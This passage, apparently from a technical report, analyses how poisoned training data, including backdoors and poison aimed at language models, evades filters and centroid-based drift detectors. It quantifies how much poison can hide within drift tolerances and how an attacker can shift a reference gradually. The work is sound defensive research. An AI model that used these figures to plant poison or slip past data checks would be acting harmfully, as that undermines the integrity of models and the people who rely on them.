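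A trusted reference prevents this because the attacker cannot move its centroids. The reference doesn't have to be very large. With the embeddings from the earlier example, the centroid of 1,000 trusted items is typically 0.026 from the true centroid, while an ordinary item is 0.84 away. A defender with such a reference would probably also notice the attack directly, since 30 poisoned items per 100 clean ones is a poison rate of 23%, far above the detection limits calculated earlier.

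The film reviews show that a filter can fail to stop an attack even when it uses the true centroids. The classifier represented each review by the words it contained, from a vocabulary of 89,527. Most of these words have little bearing on whether a review is favourable, but they give an attacker many ways to alter a review without the filter rejecting it.

The bound applies to overall error in classifiers with a convex loss, so it doesn't cover neural networks. It doesn't cover backdoors either, because they can leave overall error unchanged. Calculating the bound also requires the clean data. Steinhardt and colleagues recommend using it at the design stage to compare defences on datasets already known to be clean, not as a guarantee for a deployed system.

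### Poison that passed common filters

In 2018, the same three researchers extended their tests to five filters in *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*. Two were the sphere and slab rules. The other three discarded items that a trained classifier fitted poorly, items outside the main directions of variation, or items far from their five nearest neighbours. Each filter removed 5% of every class. With three poisoned items per 100 clean ones, a linear classifier's test error rose from 3% to 24% on the Enron collection of spam and ordinary emails, and from 12% to 29% on the IMDB film reviews. The researchers ran each filter separately and counted an attack as successful only if it raised the error substantially against all five.

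A nearest-neighbour filter misses poisoned items that lie close to one another, because each has plenty of neighbours. The sphere and slab rules miss items just inside their thresholds. Trusted centroids would not have improved these rules much, because such a small amount of poison hardly moves a class centroid. Attacks designed against filters fitted only to clean data still worked well.

However, a shift that is too small to affect a filter can still be large compared with the variation expected by chance. The Enron training set had 4,137 emails. Suppose their embeddings varied as in the earlier example, the mean of the poison was 0.8 from the mean of the clean emails, and the defender had a reference set of the same size. The poison would then raise the squared distance between the centroids by about 11 standard deviations. None of the five filters made this comparison. An attacker who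 expected it would also have to keep the average nearly unchanged, and the study doesn't show how much damage the attacker could then do.

Newer attacks on other kinds of models have also evaded filters. Hu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Stealthy World Model Manipulation via Data Poisoning*, studied models that predict how an environment will respond to a robot's actions. Their attack altered up to 10% of 5,000 recorded steps used for fine-tuning. One detector compared each recorded outcome with the prediction of a clean reference model and added up the errors over time. On a simulated pushing task, the detector had an AUC of 0.864 against a version of the attack with little weight on staying hidden. AUC here is the probability that the detector ranks a random poisoned sequence above a random clean one. With more weight on staying hidden, the AUC fell to 0.509, barely better than guessing, and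 the detector flagged only 8% of poisoned sequences.

Staying hidden probably reduced the harm too. In the second case, the robot's average score fell by only 8%, and Hu and colleagues generally found larger losses from less constrained attacks. The detector measured prediction errors and had not been adapted to the attack, so its failure is weak evidence about how far the average embedding moved.

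*The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (Furukawa and Oprea, 2026) examined poison that makes a language model more likely to reveal questions contributed by other people. With 50 poisoned examples, one model reproduced 8.84% of the other contributors' mathematics questions almost word for word, compared with 2.38% without poison. The best filter for finding the poisoned examples had an F1 score of 0.378, about what a filter would get if it found 38% of the poison and 38% of its alarms were correct.

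These filters judged individual examples, and comparing averages might work better. Furukawa and Oprea added 100 poisoned records to 5,040 clean ones by default. With an equally large reference and the embeddings from the earlier example, this comparison would reach its threshold at about 70 poisoned records if the poison were 0.8 away, and about 140 if it were 0.4 away. *Phantom Transfer* (2026) describes another kind of poison, which survived eleven defences that work on the training data.

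### A reference that moves with the data

Data sources change, so a defender may want to update the reference with new data that has passed the check. An attacker can then try to move the reference a little at a time. Kloft and Laskov (2010), in *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection*, calculated how far such an attack could move the centroid used by a network intrusion detector. The detector accepts an item if it lies within a radius *r* of the centroid, then updates the centroid to include it. The attacker knows the detector and its data but can only add items.

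An accepted item is at most *r* from the centroid, so it can move the average of *n* items by at most about *r*/*n*. If the detector keeps all its data, *n* grows and each new item has less influence. After *i* poisoned items, the total displacement is at most

*r* × ln(1 + *i*/*n*).

If the detector instead keeps a fixed number of items and discards a random old one each time it adds a new one, the expected displacement can reach *r* × *i*/*n*. The table gives the minimum number of poisoned items needed in each case, as a multiple of *n*.

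| Displacement | All data kept | Fixed number kept |
|---|---|---|
| Half a radius | 0.65 | 0.5 |
| 1 radius | 1.7 | 1 |
| 2 radii | 6.4 | 2 |
| 3 radii | 19 | 3 |

Keeping all the data makes the centroid hard to move, but it also makes the detector slow to follow legitimate changes.

These figures assume that all incoming items are poisoned. If only a share *v* is poisoned, the honest items keep pulling the centroid back, and the pull grows with the displacement. The two effects balance when *v* × *r* equals (1 − *v*) times the displacement, so on average the displacement never exceeds

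*r* × *v*/(1 − *v*),

however long the attack lasts. A share of 5% can move the centroid by 0.053 radii, and 10% by 0.11 radii.

This limit holds only if the detector keeps accepting honest items. If the centroid moves so far that the detector rejects many of them, the poisoned share of accepted items rises and the centroid moves faster. Kloft and Laskov therefore add a cap on false alarms. When the detector rejects more than a set fraction of honest items, it returns to an earlier safe state and stops updating. With a cap of 0.5%, the limit for a 10% poisoned share rises from 0.11 to 0.12 radii.

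They tested the theory on recorded requests to a web server and 20 kinds of attack. They calculated that an attacker would need to control between 5.5% and 15.2% of the traffic, depending on the kind of attack, to make the detector accept the attack as normal. For an attack calculated to need 15.2%, a simulated attempt failed at 14% and succeeded at 16%.

The bounds apply to a detector of single items, but a defender who compares whole datasets and replaces the reference after each passed check has a similar problem. In the example with 100,000 items, a shift of 0.0005 raises an alarm in about 0.5% of comparisons, only slightly more than the 0.34% for clean data. Forty such shifts in the same direction add up to 0.02, equivalent to a poison rate of 2.5% at a distance of 0.8. A defender who checks each version only against the previous one would probably miss all forty. Comparing the last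 version with the first would reveal the change, because the squared distance would be about 200 standard deviations larger than expected for clean data.

A defender who updates the reference should therefore keep the original too, because new data can't move it. Limiting how many items each source can contribute also helps by keeping *v* small, as long as the attacker can't pretend to be many separate sources.

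### The claim that effective poisoning is always detectable

In *Provably effective detection of effective data poisoning attacks*, Esfandiari, MacPhee and colleagues (2025) say they have proved that any attack that effectively poisons a dataset can be detected, even if the attacker has unlimited computing power. Their method, the Conformal Separability Test, checks whether a clean dataset and a suspect one support incompatible labels for the same item.

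The test relies on exchangeability, which means that every ordering of the items is equally likely. Independent draws from one source are exchangeable. So are cards dealt from a shuffled deck, although each card changes the odds for the next. If a new item is exchangeable with the items in a dataset, it is equally likely to have any rank among them, from the most typical to the strangest.

To use this, the defender chooses a score for how poorly an item and its label fit a dataset. Esfandiari and colleagues give distance from the class centroid as one example. For each possible label, the defender computes a p-value, the share of items that fit the dataset no better than the new item would with that label. A label counts as plausible if its p-value exceeds a threshold, and the correct label of a clean item should be judged implausible at a rate no higher than that threshold.

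Suppose the test item is a picture of a ship with a trigger that makes a poisoned classifier label it a truck. The p-values might be as follows.

| Label | Clean dataset | Suspect dataset | Smaller of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ship | 0.60 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Truck | 0.03 | 0.80 | 0.03 |
| Car | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

The test takes the largest number in the last column, here 0.03. This is below the threshold of 0.05, so no label is plausible under both datasets and the test flags the picture. An ordinary picture of a ship would have a high p-value for "ship" under both and would pass.

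If both datasets are clean, each set of plausible labels misses the correct one at most 5% of the time. Esfandiari and colleagues multiply the two probabilities of including it, which limits false alarms to 9.75%. This assumes that the two results are independent, but they concern the same item, and the datasets may share most of their contents. Adding the two 5% error probabilities instead gives a limit of 10% without that assumption.

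The guarantee of detecting poison is much weaker than it sounds, because it follows almost directly from the definition of an effective attack. An attack counts as effective only if the attacker's label is implausible under the clean dataset and the only plausible one under the poisoned dataset. The two sets of plausible labels then have nothing in common, which is the condition for the test to flag a picture. If "ship" had a p-value of 0.10 under the suspect dataset, the classifier could still call the picture a truck, but the attack would not count as effective at this threshold and the test would not flag the picture.

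The definition also depends on the score. If the defender scores items by their distance from the class centroid, a few poisoned items will barely change any p-value. The theorem then holds only because the attack no longer counts as effective, even if it controls a neural network trained on the same data.

In their experiments, Esfandiari and colleagues used a score based on a trained classifier's output probabilities. They put a small patch on images from CIFAR-10 and GTSRB, a collection of traffic signs. The next table gives the results with a threshold of 0.05. An attack succeeds if the classifier assigns the attack's target label to an image with the patch.

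| Dataset | Poison rate | Attack success | Poisoned images missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.002% | 69% | 48% | 0.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.01% | 97.6% | 6.4% | 0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 1% | 100% | 1.4% | 1.6% |
| GTSRB | 0.01% | 88% | 27.5% | 0.16% |
| GTSRB | 0.1% | 99.6% | 2.3% | 0% |
| GTSRB | 1% | 99.98% | 1.7% | 0% |

The test works well against strong attacks, but its definition of effectiveness differs from the ordinary one, as the fourth row shows. The attack succeeded on 88% of the traffic signs and the test flagged at most 72.5%, so roughly 15% must have fooled the classifier without being flagged. The poison rates also understate how many different images could have been poisoned, because the experimenters chose new random images in every training pass. At a rate of 0.01%, up to 1,000 different CIFAR-10 images could have carried the patch over 200 passes.

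The test was also tried against Witches' Brew, a clean-label attack that makes small changes to some training images so that a classifier mislabels another, unaltered image. With 1.1% of the data poisoned, the attack succeeded in 35 of 100 trials. At a threshold of 0.15, the test missed 9% of cases and had a false positive rate of 3%.

All these tests compared the suspect data with a version known to be clean. A defender without a clean version cannot run the test, and if the reference contains the same poison, both datasets will support the same wrong label. The formal definition covers only classification and attacks that alter existing items, so it leaves out attacks that add items, such as the 250 poisoned documents in the last section. A defender who uses a score like the one in these experiments also has to train a model on each dataset.

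### Hiding the test from the attacker

An attacker can match a known statistic more easily than an unknown one. *Keyed Non-Parametric Hypothesis Tests Protecting Machine Learning From Poisoning Attacks* (Cheng, Chu and colleagues, 2020) proposes making part of the test secret. The defender applies a secret transformation, the key, to both the trusted and the new data before comparing them. This is compatible with Kerckhoffs's principle, because the attacker may know everything about the method except the key.

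Suppose the trusted values are −1, 0 and 1, and the new values are −3, 0 and 3. Both sets average zero. If the defender secretly replaces every value *x* with *x*² + *x*, the trusted average becomes 0.67 and the new average becomes 6. Replacing *x* with *x*³ would leave both averages at zero, so the defender should use several different transformations.

Cheng and colleagues used nine random polynomials in each test. They applied the Mann–Whitney test, which checks whether values from one dataset tend to rank higher than those from the other, and combined the nine p-values using Stouffer's method. In one example without a key, the Mann–Whitney test gave a p-value of 0.99 for two completely different distributions because both were symmetric around the same value. With the key, the combined p-values stayed near zero for poisoned data in 1,000 simulations of each case, and clean data seemed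 largely unaffected.

The evidence comes only from simulated single numbers, with 50 values in each group. Stouffer's method also treats the nine p-values as independent, which they are not when they come from the same data. A defender could avoid assuming independence by repeatedly shuffling samples between the two datasets and recomputing the combined result each time.

For embeddings, the transformation must be nonlinear, because a secret rotation or any other linear transformation keeps equal centroids equal. The random Fourier features described earlier would be a natural choice. The defender could draw new random numbers for each check, keep them secret, and compare the averages of the resulting features. This requires the trusted items or their embeddings. Published average features would not be enough, because an attacker would also have the random numbers released with them.

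A key makes it harder to design poison that cancels out in the test, but it doesn't help distinguish a tiny amount of poison from sampling noise. If an attacker can submit data and then watch whether the model's behaviour changes, each attempt also reveals something about what the test accepts. Cheng and colleagues exclude this possibility by assuming that nobody can use the model until training is complete.

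## False alarms on data that changes by itself

A centroid comparison can also raise an alarm when there is no attacker. Datasets change between versions for ordinary reasons, and with enough items the test will detect nearly all of these changes. The defender therefore has to decide how much change to treat as normal, and poison that moves the centroid by less than that amount will usually go unnoticed.

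### Ordinary reasons for a shift

New topics move the average embedding of any dataset that follows the news. In *Tracking the Temporal Dynamics of News Coverage of Catastrophic and Violent Events*, Lugos and Gruppi (2026) collected 126,602 articles from the weeks around 12 shootings, fires, storms and similar events in the United States. For each event, they averaged the embeddings of each day's articles about it, smoothed the averages, and measured how far they moved from one day to the next. The movement peaked four or five days after the event. The volume of coverage also peaked around then and returned to its usual level after ten days.

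The meaning of a label can also change. *TiC-CLIP* (Garg, Farajtabar et al., 2023) added dates to 12.7 billion image-caption pairs from 2014 to 2022. Early pictures of masks mostly showed masquerade masks, and later ones showed surgical masks. The centroid of a "mask" class would probably have moved even though every label was correct. In a separate collection of Flickr photographs, the Fréchet distance between the CLIP embeddings of the first period and those of later periods grew over time.

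A dataset's mix of sources can change while each source stays the same. If a crawler visits more forums than before, the average embedding moves towards those of forum posts. Some of these changes recur regularly. *Context-Aware Drift Detection* (Cobb and Van Looveren, 2022) mentions food orders that depend on the weather and apps whose users differ in age on different days of the week. A reference collected in one season will be slightly wrong for the others.

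Developers can also shift a dataset's embeddings when they process it. Suppose 5% of a dataset consists of copies of one legal notice, whose embedding is 0.8 from the average of everything else. Removing the copies moves the centroid by 0.05 × 0.8 = 0.04, as much as adding 5% poison at the same distance would. Deduplication can also change the mix of dates in a dataset. Garg and colleagues, for example, kept only the earliest copy of each image-text pair. They also found preliminary evidence that filtering with a ready-made CLIP model favours older data.

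A badly chosen statistic can change even when the content doesn't. Szandala and Raczkowski (2026), in *Does the Explanation Drift Before the Guarantee?*, monitored how much a model relied on particular connections in a graph, a network of linked points. When they renumbered the points, their first statistic showed a loss of 69% in artificial graphs and 83% in real ones. Grouping connections by their position in the network instead of by number reduced both figures to zero. Reordering the items doesn't move a centroid, but changing any preprocessing step or the encoder version can.

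### Drift in twelve years of web text

In *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem*, Thomas, Block and Goldblum (2026) measured how far the centroid of real training data moves over time. They used FineWeb-Edu (2013–2025), DCLM-Baseline (2013–2022) and Nemotron-CC (2013–2024), three collections of filtered Common Crawl text for training language models. For each year, they averaged the embeddings of that year's documents and measured the Euclidean distance from the 2013 average.

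The distance from the 2013 text grew almost every year in all three collections, with each of three encoders. Drift within one collection became about as large as the 2013 distance between DCLM and Nemotron, and half the 2013 distance between FineWeb and DCLM. A defender who used the 2013 text as a reference for recent text would see a gap as large as if someone had supplied a different dataset.

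The embeddings mostly moved together rather than spreading out. For two of the encoders, the average distance from a document to its tenth-nearest neighbour changed by less than a tenth as much as the centroid did. A centroid comparison is therefore especially prone to false alarms from this kind of drift, because it measures that shared movement.

Some of the drift came from the crawler rather than the web. The topics in all three collections changed most sharply in 2017, just after Common Crawl began to include pages within two links of a million popular sites. The number of websites that year doubled in FineWeb and tripled in the other two collections. AI-generated text may have contributed later. In the two collections that continue past 2022, a detector's estimate of the share of AI-generated text stayed flat until ChatGPT's release in November 2022, then rose sharply. The drift began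 long before that, so AI-generated text can't explain most of it. The filters probably can't either, because the average quality scores in FineWeb and DCLM hardly changed.

Drift can matter to a developer even when nobody has tampered with the data. Thomas and colleagues trained a separate small language model on each year's text and found that each model best predicted text from nearby years. Prediction quality fell more when models predicted text newer than their training data than when they predicted older text.

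### The sixes in MNIST

Two datasets can differ significantly even when they were designed to be alike. Thomas and colleagues recount that in a competition run by NIST, census workers wrote the training digits and high-school students wrote the test digits. Systems that had error rates below 1% on other digits from the census workers did much worse on the students' digits. Partly because of this mismatch, Yann LeCun later made MNIST by dividing each group's writers between the training and test sets, with no writer in both sets.

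The two sets still differ. Rabanser and colleagues found that the sixes differed in tilt and that the test sixes were more open and better centred. A Kolmogorov–Smirnov test on the pixels gave a p-value of 2.7 × 10⁻¹⁰, far below the threshold of 6.3 × 10⁻⁵ set by a Bonferroni correction for testing hundreds of pixels. They also checked whether the difference was harmful and found no cause for concern.

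The p-value is probably too small because the images, like pages from one website, are not independent. One person's sixes tend to lean the same way, and all of that person's digits are in the same set.

### Why large datasets need a tolerance

With more data, a test can detect smaller differences. In the earlier example, a typical item is 0.84 from the centroid. Suppose harmless drift causes a true difference of 0.001 between two releases of that dataset. The next table shows how much this drift adds to the squared distance between their centroids, in standard deviations of the sampling noise.

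| Items in each dataset | Standard deviations added by a drift of 0.001 |
|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.05 |
| 100,000 | 0.5 |
| 1,000,000 | 5 |
| 10,000,000 | 50 |

With a threshold of three standard deviations, the test rarely detects this drift in 100,000 items, usually detects it in a million and always detects it in ten million, although the drift is the same each time. Liu and Gandy (2026) explain in *Kernel Tests of Equivalence* that a test for exact equality will in practice always reject given enough data, because no real source matches another perfectly.

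It is more useful to choose a tolerance and test whether the true shift is larger. Liu and Gandy distinguish two ways to do this. In a robust test, the null hypothesis is that the shift is within the tolerance, and rejecting it is evidence that the shift is larger. In an equivalence test, the null hypothesis is that the shift is at least as large as the tolerance, and rejecting it is evidence that the shift is smaller. Failing to find a large shift doesn't show that the shift is small, because the dataset may have been too small for the test to detect one.

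Suppose the tolerance is 0.01 and each dataset has 100,000 items. If the true shift were exactly 0.01, the observed distance between the centroids would nearly always fall between 0.0095 and 0.0117 (three standard deviations either way). A distance above 0.0117 is therefore good evidence that the shift exceeds the tolerance, and one below 0.0095 is good evidence that it doesn't. A distance between those values is inconclusive. With only 1,000 items in each dataset, the noise is so large that even two samples from the same source would pass the equivalence test only about once in 1,000 comparisons.

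Liu and Gandy's tests use MMD, so they cover more than changes in the average. One version approximates the noise with a normal distribution and can produce too many false findings of equivalence when the tolerance is small. Another resamples the data many times, which controls this error better but makes it harder to confirm that two similar sources are equivalent.

### How much drift is normal

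The best guide to a tolerance is how far the centroid moved between earlier releases that the defender has good reason to think are clean. Liu, He and Huang (2024), in *Time Matters*, made a similar comparison on medical text, including 331,794 hospital notes divided into three-year periods. They averaged the embeddings for each period and measured the distances between the averages. To estimate how much distance chance alone would produce, they also compared random halves of each period. Hospital notes from neighbouring periods were more alike than notes from periods further apart.

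Comparing random halves of one release measures the sampling noise, and comparing successive releases measures the noise plus ordinary drift. The tolerance in a poisoning check has to cover the difference between the two.

A short history gives only a rough tolerance. Twelve monthly releases provide 11 gaps between consecutive releases. If the defender uses the largest gap as the limit and the next release behaves like the others, it has a 1 in 12 chance of exceeding that limit, or about one false alarm over the following year. Reducing the chance to 1% would take 99 earlier gaps, which is more than eight years of monthly releases, and the oldest releases may no longer be a good guide. The 2017 expansion of Common Crawl would have exceeded a limit based on the years before it.

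Default settings are usually a poor substitute for such a history. In Szandala and Raczkowski's experiments, an MMD test on the number of connections per point gave a false alarm in 87% of runs where the graph had changed harmlessly. They then raised the test's threshold until the harmless runs no longer set it off. In runs where the graph was gradually damaged, the test still typically gave a warning about eight steps before the model's predictions became unreliable. However, they tuned and tested the threshold on the same kind of harmless change, so other kinds might still cause false alarms.

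### Poison that fits inside the tolerance

Suppose normal releases move the mean embedding by 0.01, so the defender ignores shifts up to that size. If poisoned items lie 0.8 from the items they replace, they move the mean by 0.8 times the poison rate, so the defender can miss rates below 0.01/0.8 = 1.25%. In a dataset of 100,000 items, that is 1,250 poisoned items, compared with about 300 if the defender only had to allow for sampling noise.

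With the tolerance in place, more data doesn't make small amounts of poison much easier to detect. Sampling noise alone would hide poison rates up to about 0.1% with a million items in each dataset, and only up to 0.01% with 100 million. The tolerance keeps the limit near 1.25% at both sizes, so about 12,500 poisoned items could go undetected in a dataset of a million, and about 1.25 million in a dataset of 100 million.

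The limit depends on the direction of the drift relative to the poison. If the release has drifted by 0.006 and the poison pushes at right angles to the drift, the poison can move the mean by only 0.008 before the total shift reaches 0.01, so the limit falls to 1%. If the poison pushes directly against a drift of 0.01, it can move the mean by 0.02, to the same distance on the other side of its starting point, so the limit is 2.5%.

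The tolerance must also grow as the reference ages. Twelve monthly shifts of 0.01 add up to 0.12 if they all point the same way, or about 0.035 if their directions are unrelated. A defender with a year-old reference would therefore miss poison rates of up to 15% in the first case and 4.3% in the second.

### Five drift detectors over 30 days

Singh (2026), in *When Drift Detectors Cry Wolf*, counted how often common detectors raise alarms when nothing has changed. The study used Adult Income, a tabular dataset of about 30,000 records with 14 columns such as age. Singh simulated 30 days of monitoring by drawing a random batch from the same data for each day and comparing it with a fixed reference. In a separate experiment, the ages gradually rose by up to 20 years.

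The first detector was the population stability index (PSI), which banks often use to monitor credit scores. It divides a column's values into ranges and adds up (new share − old share) × ln(new share/old share) over them. Another, least-squares density difference (LSDD), estimates the difference between two distributions directly. The other three were the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, MMD and a classifier trained to tell the batch from the reference. The table gives averages over five repetitions, and its last column is for batches of 200.

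| Detector | False-alarm days out of 30, batches of 50 | Batches of 100 | Batches of 200 | Days detected after a 20-year rise in age |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PSI | 30 | 29 | 1.6 | 84% |
| Classifier | 3.0 | 1.0 | 0.4 | 46% |
| LSDD | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 74% |
| Kolmogorov–Smirnov | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 90% |
| MMD | 0.4 | 0 | 0 | 0% |

PSI did badly on small batches because its threshold was fixed at 0.2 regardless of batch size. With ten equally full ranges and a large reference, chance alone gives an average PSI of about 9 divided by the batch size, which is 0.18 for a batch of 50 and 0.045 for a batch of 200. With 14 columns and a batch of 50, at least one column will nearly always exceed 0.2. A fixed cutoff for the distance between centroids would have the same flaw.

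MMD raised hardly any false alarms, but it also missed every change in age, so the lack of an alarm was no evidence that the data was unchanged. The misses may have come from how the data was prepared. Singh doesn't mention putting the columns on a common scale, and without that step, columns with large values, such as capital gains, could have hidden a 20-year change in age.

Singh also writes that a Bonferroni correction greatly reduced false alarms, but the paper's tables don't support this. The counts with and without the correction are identical for all three tests that used it, at all ten batch sizes from 50 to 500. The corrected threshold of 0.007 is also wrong for 14 columns, since 0.05/14 is about 0.0036. The software may have already corrected the "standard" Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which could explain why its counts didn't change. Without a correction, 14 independent tests at the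 5% level would raise a false alarm on about 15 of 30 clean days, but Singh counted fewer than one.

### Two hundred sources, once a week

A low false positive rate can still produce many false alarms. Suppose a defender tests 200 sources every week and each test has a 1% false positive rate. That makes 10,400 tests and about 104 false alarms a year. If there is one real incident that year, only one of about 105 alarms would be real, even if the test never misses. The people who investigate alarms may stop taking them seriously before the real one arrives.

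Correcting for repeated tests removes most of these alarms with a modest loss of sensitivity. The defender would lower the false positive rate to 1 in 10,400 to expect only one false alarm a year. If the embeddings vary equally in 100 directions, this raises the threshold from about 2.5 standard deviations to 4.3. With 100,000 items in each source and its reference, the smallest detectable poison rate then rises from 0.28% to 0.37%.

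The defender could also investigate only sources that raise an alarm two weeks in a row. If the weeks were independent, this would also leave about one false alarm a year. But it delays every investigation by a week, and the weeks are not fully independent if the defender uses the same reference each time.

Neither method helps with drift, because a source that has really changed will fail the stricter test and will fail again the next week. To avoid those alarms, the defender needs a tolerance or a comparison that accounts for the cause of the drift.

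### Comparing like with like

Cobb and Van Looveren observe that people often respond to unwanted alarms by making the detector less sensitive, which also hides the changes they want to find. They suggest comparing items only with reference items from the same context, such as the same source, topic or time of day. The arithmetic of averages shows why this can work. If a dataset consists of several groups, then

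centroid shift = sum of (change in share × old group mean) + sum of (new share × change in group mean).

The first sum comes from the mix of groups, and the second from changes within them.

Suppose a dataset of 100,000 items is 60% news and 40% forum posts, and the two groups' means are 0.5 apart. In the next release the shares are 58% and 42%, which moves the overall centroid by 0.02 × 0.5 = 0.01. Someone has also poisoned 420 of the 42,000 forum posts, and the poisoned posts lie 0.8 from the forum mean. This moves the forum mean by 0.008 but the overall centroid by only 0.0034, so the change in the mix could easily hide it. If the defender compares the forum posts only with the 40,000 forum posts in the reference, the poison raises the squared distance between the two means by about 13 standard deviations.

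When the context is a continuous quantity such as brightness, simple groups may not be enough. Cobb and Van Looveren's method uses a version of MMD that compares items in similar contexts. It also takes context into account when shuffling. If 90% of the night photographs belong to the new dataset, each night photograph has a 90% chance of going into the "new" group in every shuffle. The shuffled datasets then have about the same balance of day and night as the real ones, so a difference in that balance doesn't raise an alarm.

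Comparing data within each context makes the groups smaller and noisier, and adds more tests to correct for. It also doesn't work for contexts missing from the reference. For example, a reference from 2018 has no articles about COVID-19. For seasonal data, the defender could compare December with the previous December, but that adds a year of other drift.

An attacker can also exploit whatever change the defender permits. For example, if an attacker adds thousands of ordinary-looking articles that favour one company, the only visible change might be a larger share of business news. A defender who compares embeddings only within each topic could miss this, and should therefore also limit how much each topic's share may change.

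### Refreshing the reference

Replacing the reference after each accepted release keeps the tolerance small. In the earlier example, a reference one month old needs a tolerance of 0.01, while one a year old may need 0.12. The defender should properly review each new reference before using it and also keep the original, because an attacker could otherwise move the reference a little at a time.

Reviewing new data each time the reference is refreshed takes work, so a defender could refresh it only when ordinary drift uses up most of the tolerance. Berruz Chungata and colleagues similarly retrained malware classifiers only after detecting drift.

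Reviewing a random sample is a weak check. At a poison rate of 1.25%, a sample of 1,000 images contains about 12 poisoned ones. If the poisoned images had correct labels, reviewers as good as Zeng and colleagues' experts would reject only about two.

### Telling drift from tampering

Reviewers can do better by looking first at the items that best separate the new data from the reference. Rabanser and colleagues found the MNIST sixes this way. Such a search always finds something, as SCR's results without class screening showed, so reviewers should run it after the test raises an alarm, not instead of the test.

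If most of these items are about a recent flood, the defender can set the flood articles aside and repeat the comparison. If the gap then falls within the tolerance, those articles account for it. A person has to choose which group to set aside. Rabanser and colleagues tried to automatically find the items whose removal would make a difference less significant, but had little success.

Each innocent cause also suggests a check of its own:

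| Possible cause | What the defender would expect | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| New topic | Many unrelated sources shift in a similar direction at the same time | Compare the affected sources with each other |
| Changed mix of sources | Shares change but the average within each source doesn't | Count the items from each source |
| Season | A similar shift at the same time last year | Compare with last year's release |
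| New processing or deduplication | The shift begins when the software changes | Run the reference's raw files through the new software |
| New encoder version | The reference's own centroid moves | Embed the reference again |

These checks can explain a shift, but they can't rule out an attack that happened at the same time. For example, someone could add poisoned articles about a flood in the week it happens. If a known cause accounts for 0.008 of a 0.02 shift, the remaining 0.012 still needs an explanation.

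Measuring a classifier's accuracy on new data is of limited help in telling harmless changes from poisoning. Rabanser and colleagues' check for harm needed correct labels for only a hundredth to a thousandth as many items as the full sample. In one case, the reference showed objects from one side and the new data showed them from the other. The tests detected the difference easily, but the classifier's accuracy didn't suffer. However, this check only measures whether new data will reduce an existing model's accuracy. A photograph with a small sticker and a false label could pass because a classifier trained on clean data ignores the sticker, but training on that photograph could still plant a backdoor.

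Drift alarms may not coincide with poisoned items. *Online AutoML* (2026) examined attacks on models that monitor networks of connected devices, and used a detector that tracks a model's predictions over time. When the attacker changed labels, the detector's alarms showed no clear overlap with the altered samples. The study warns against treating detected drift as proof of poisoning. An investigator who finds an innocent explanation for an alarm also learns little about whether the rest of the dataset is clean.
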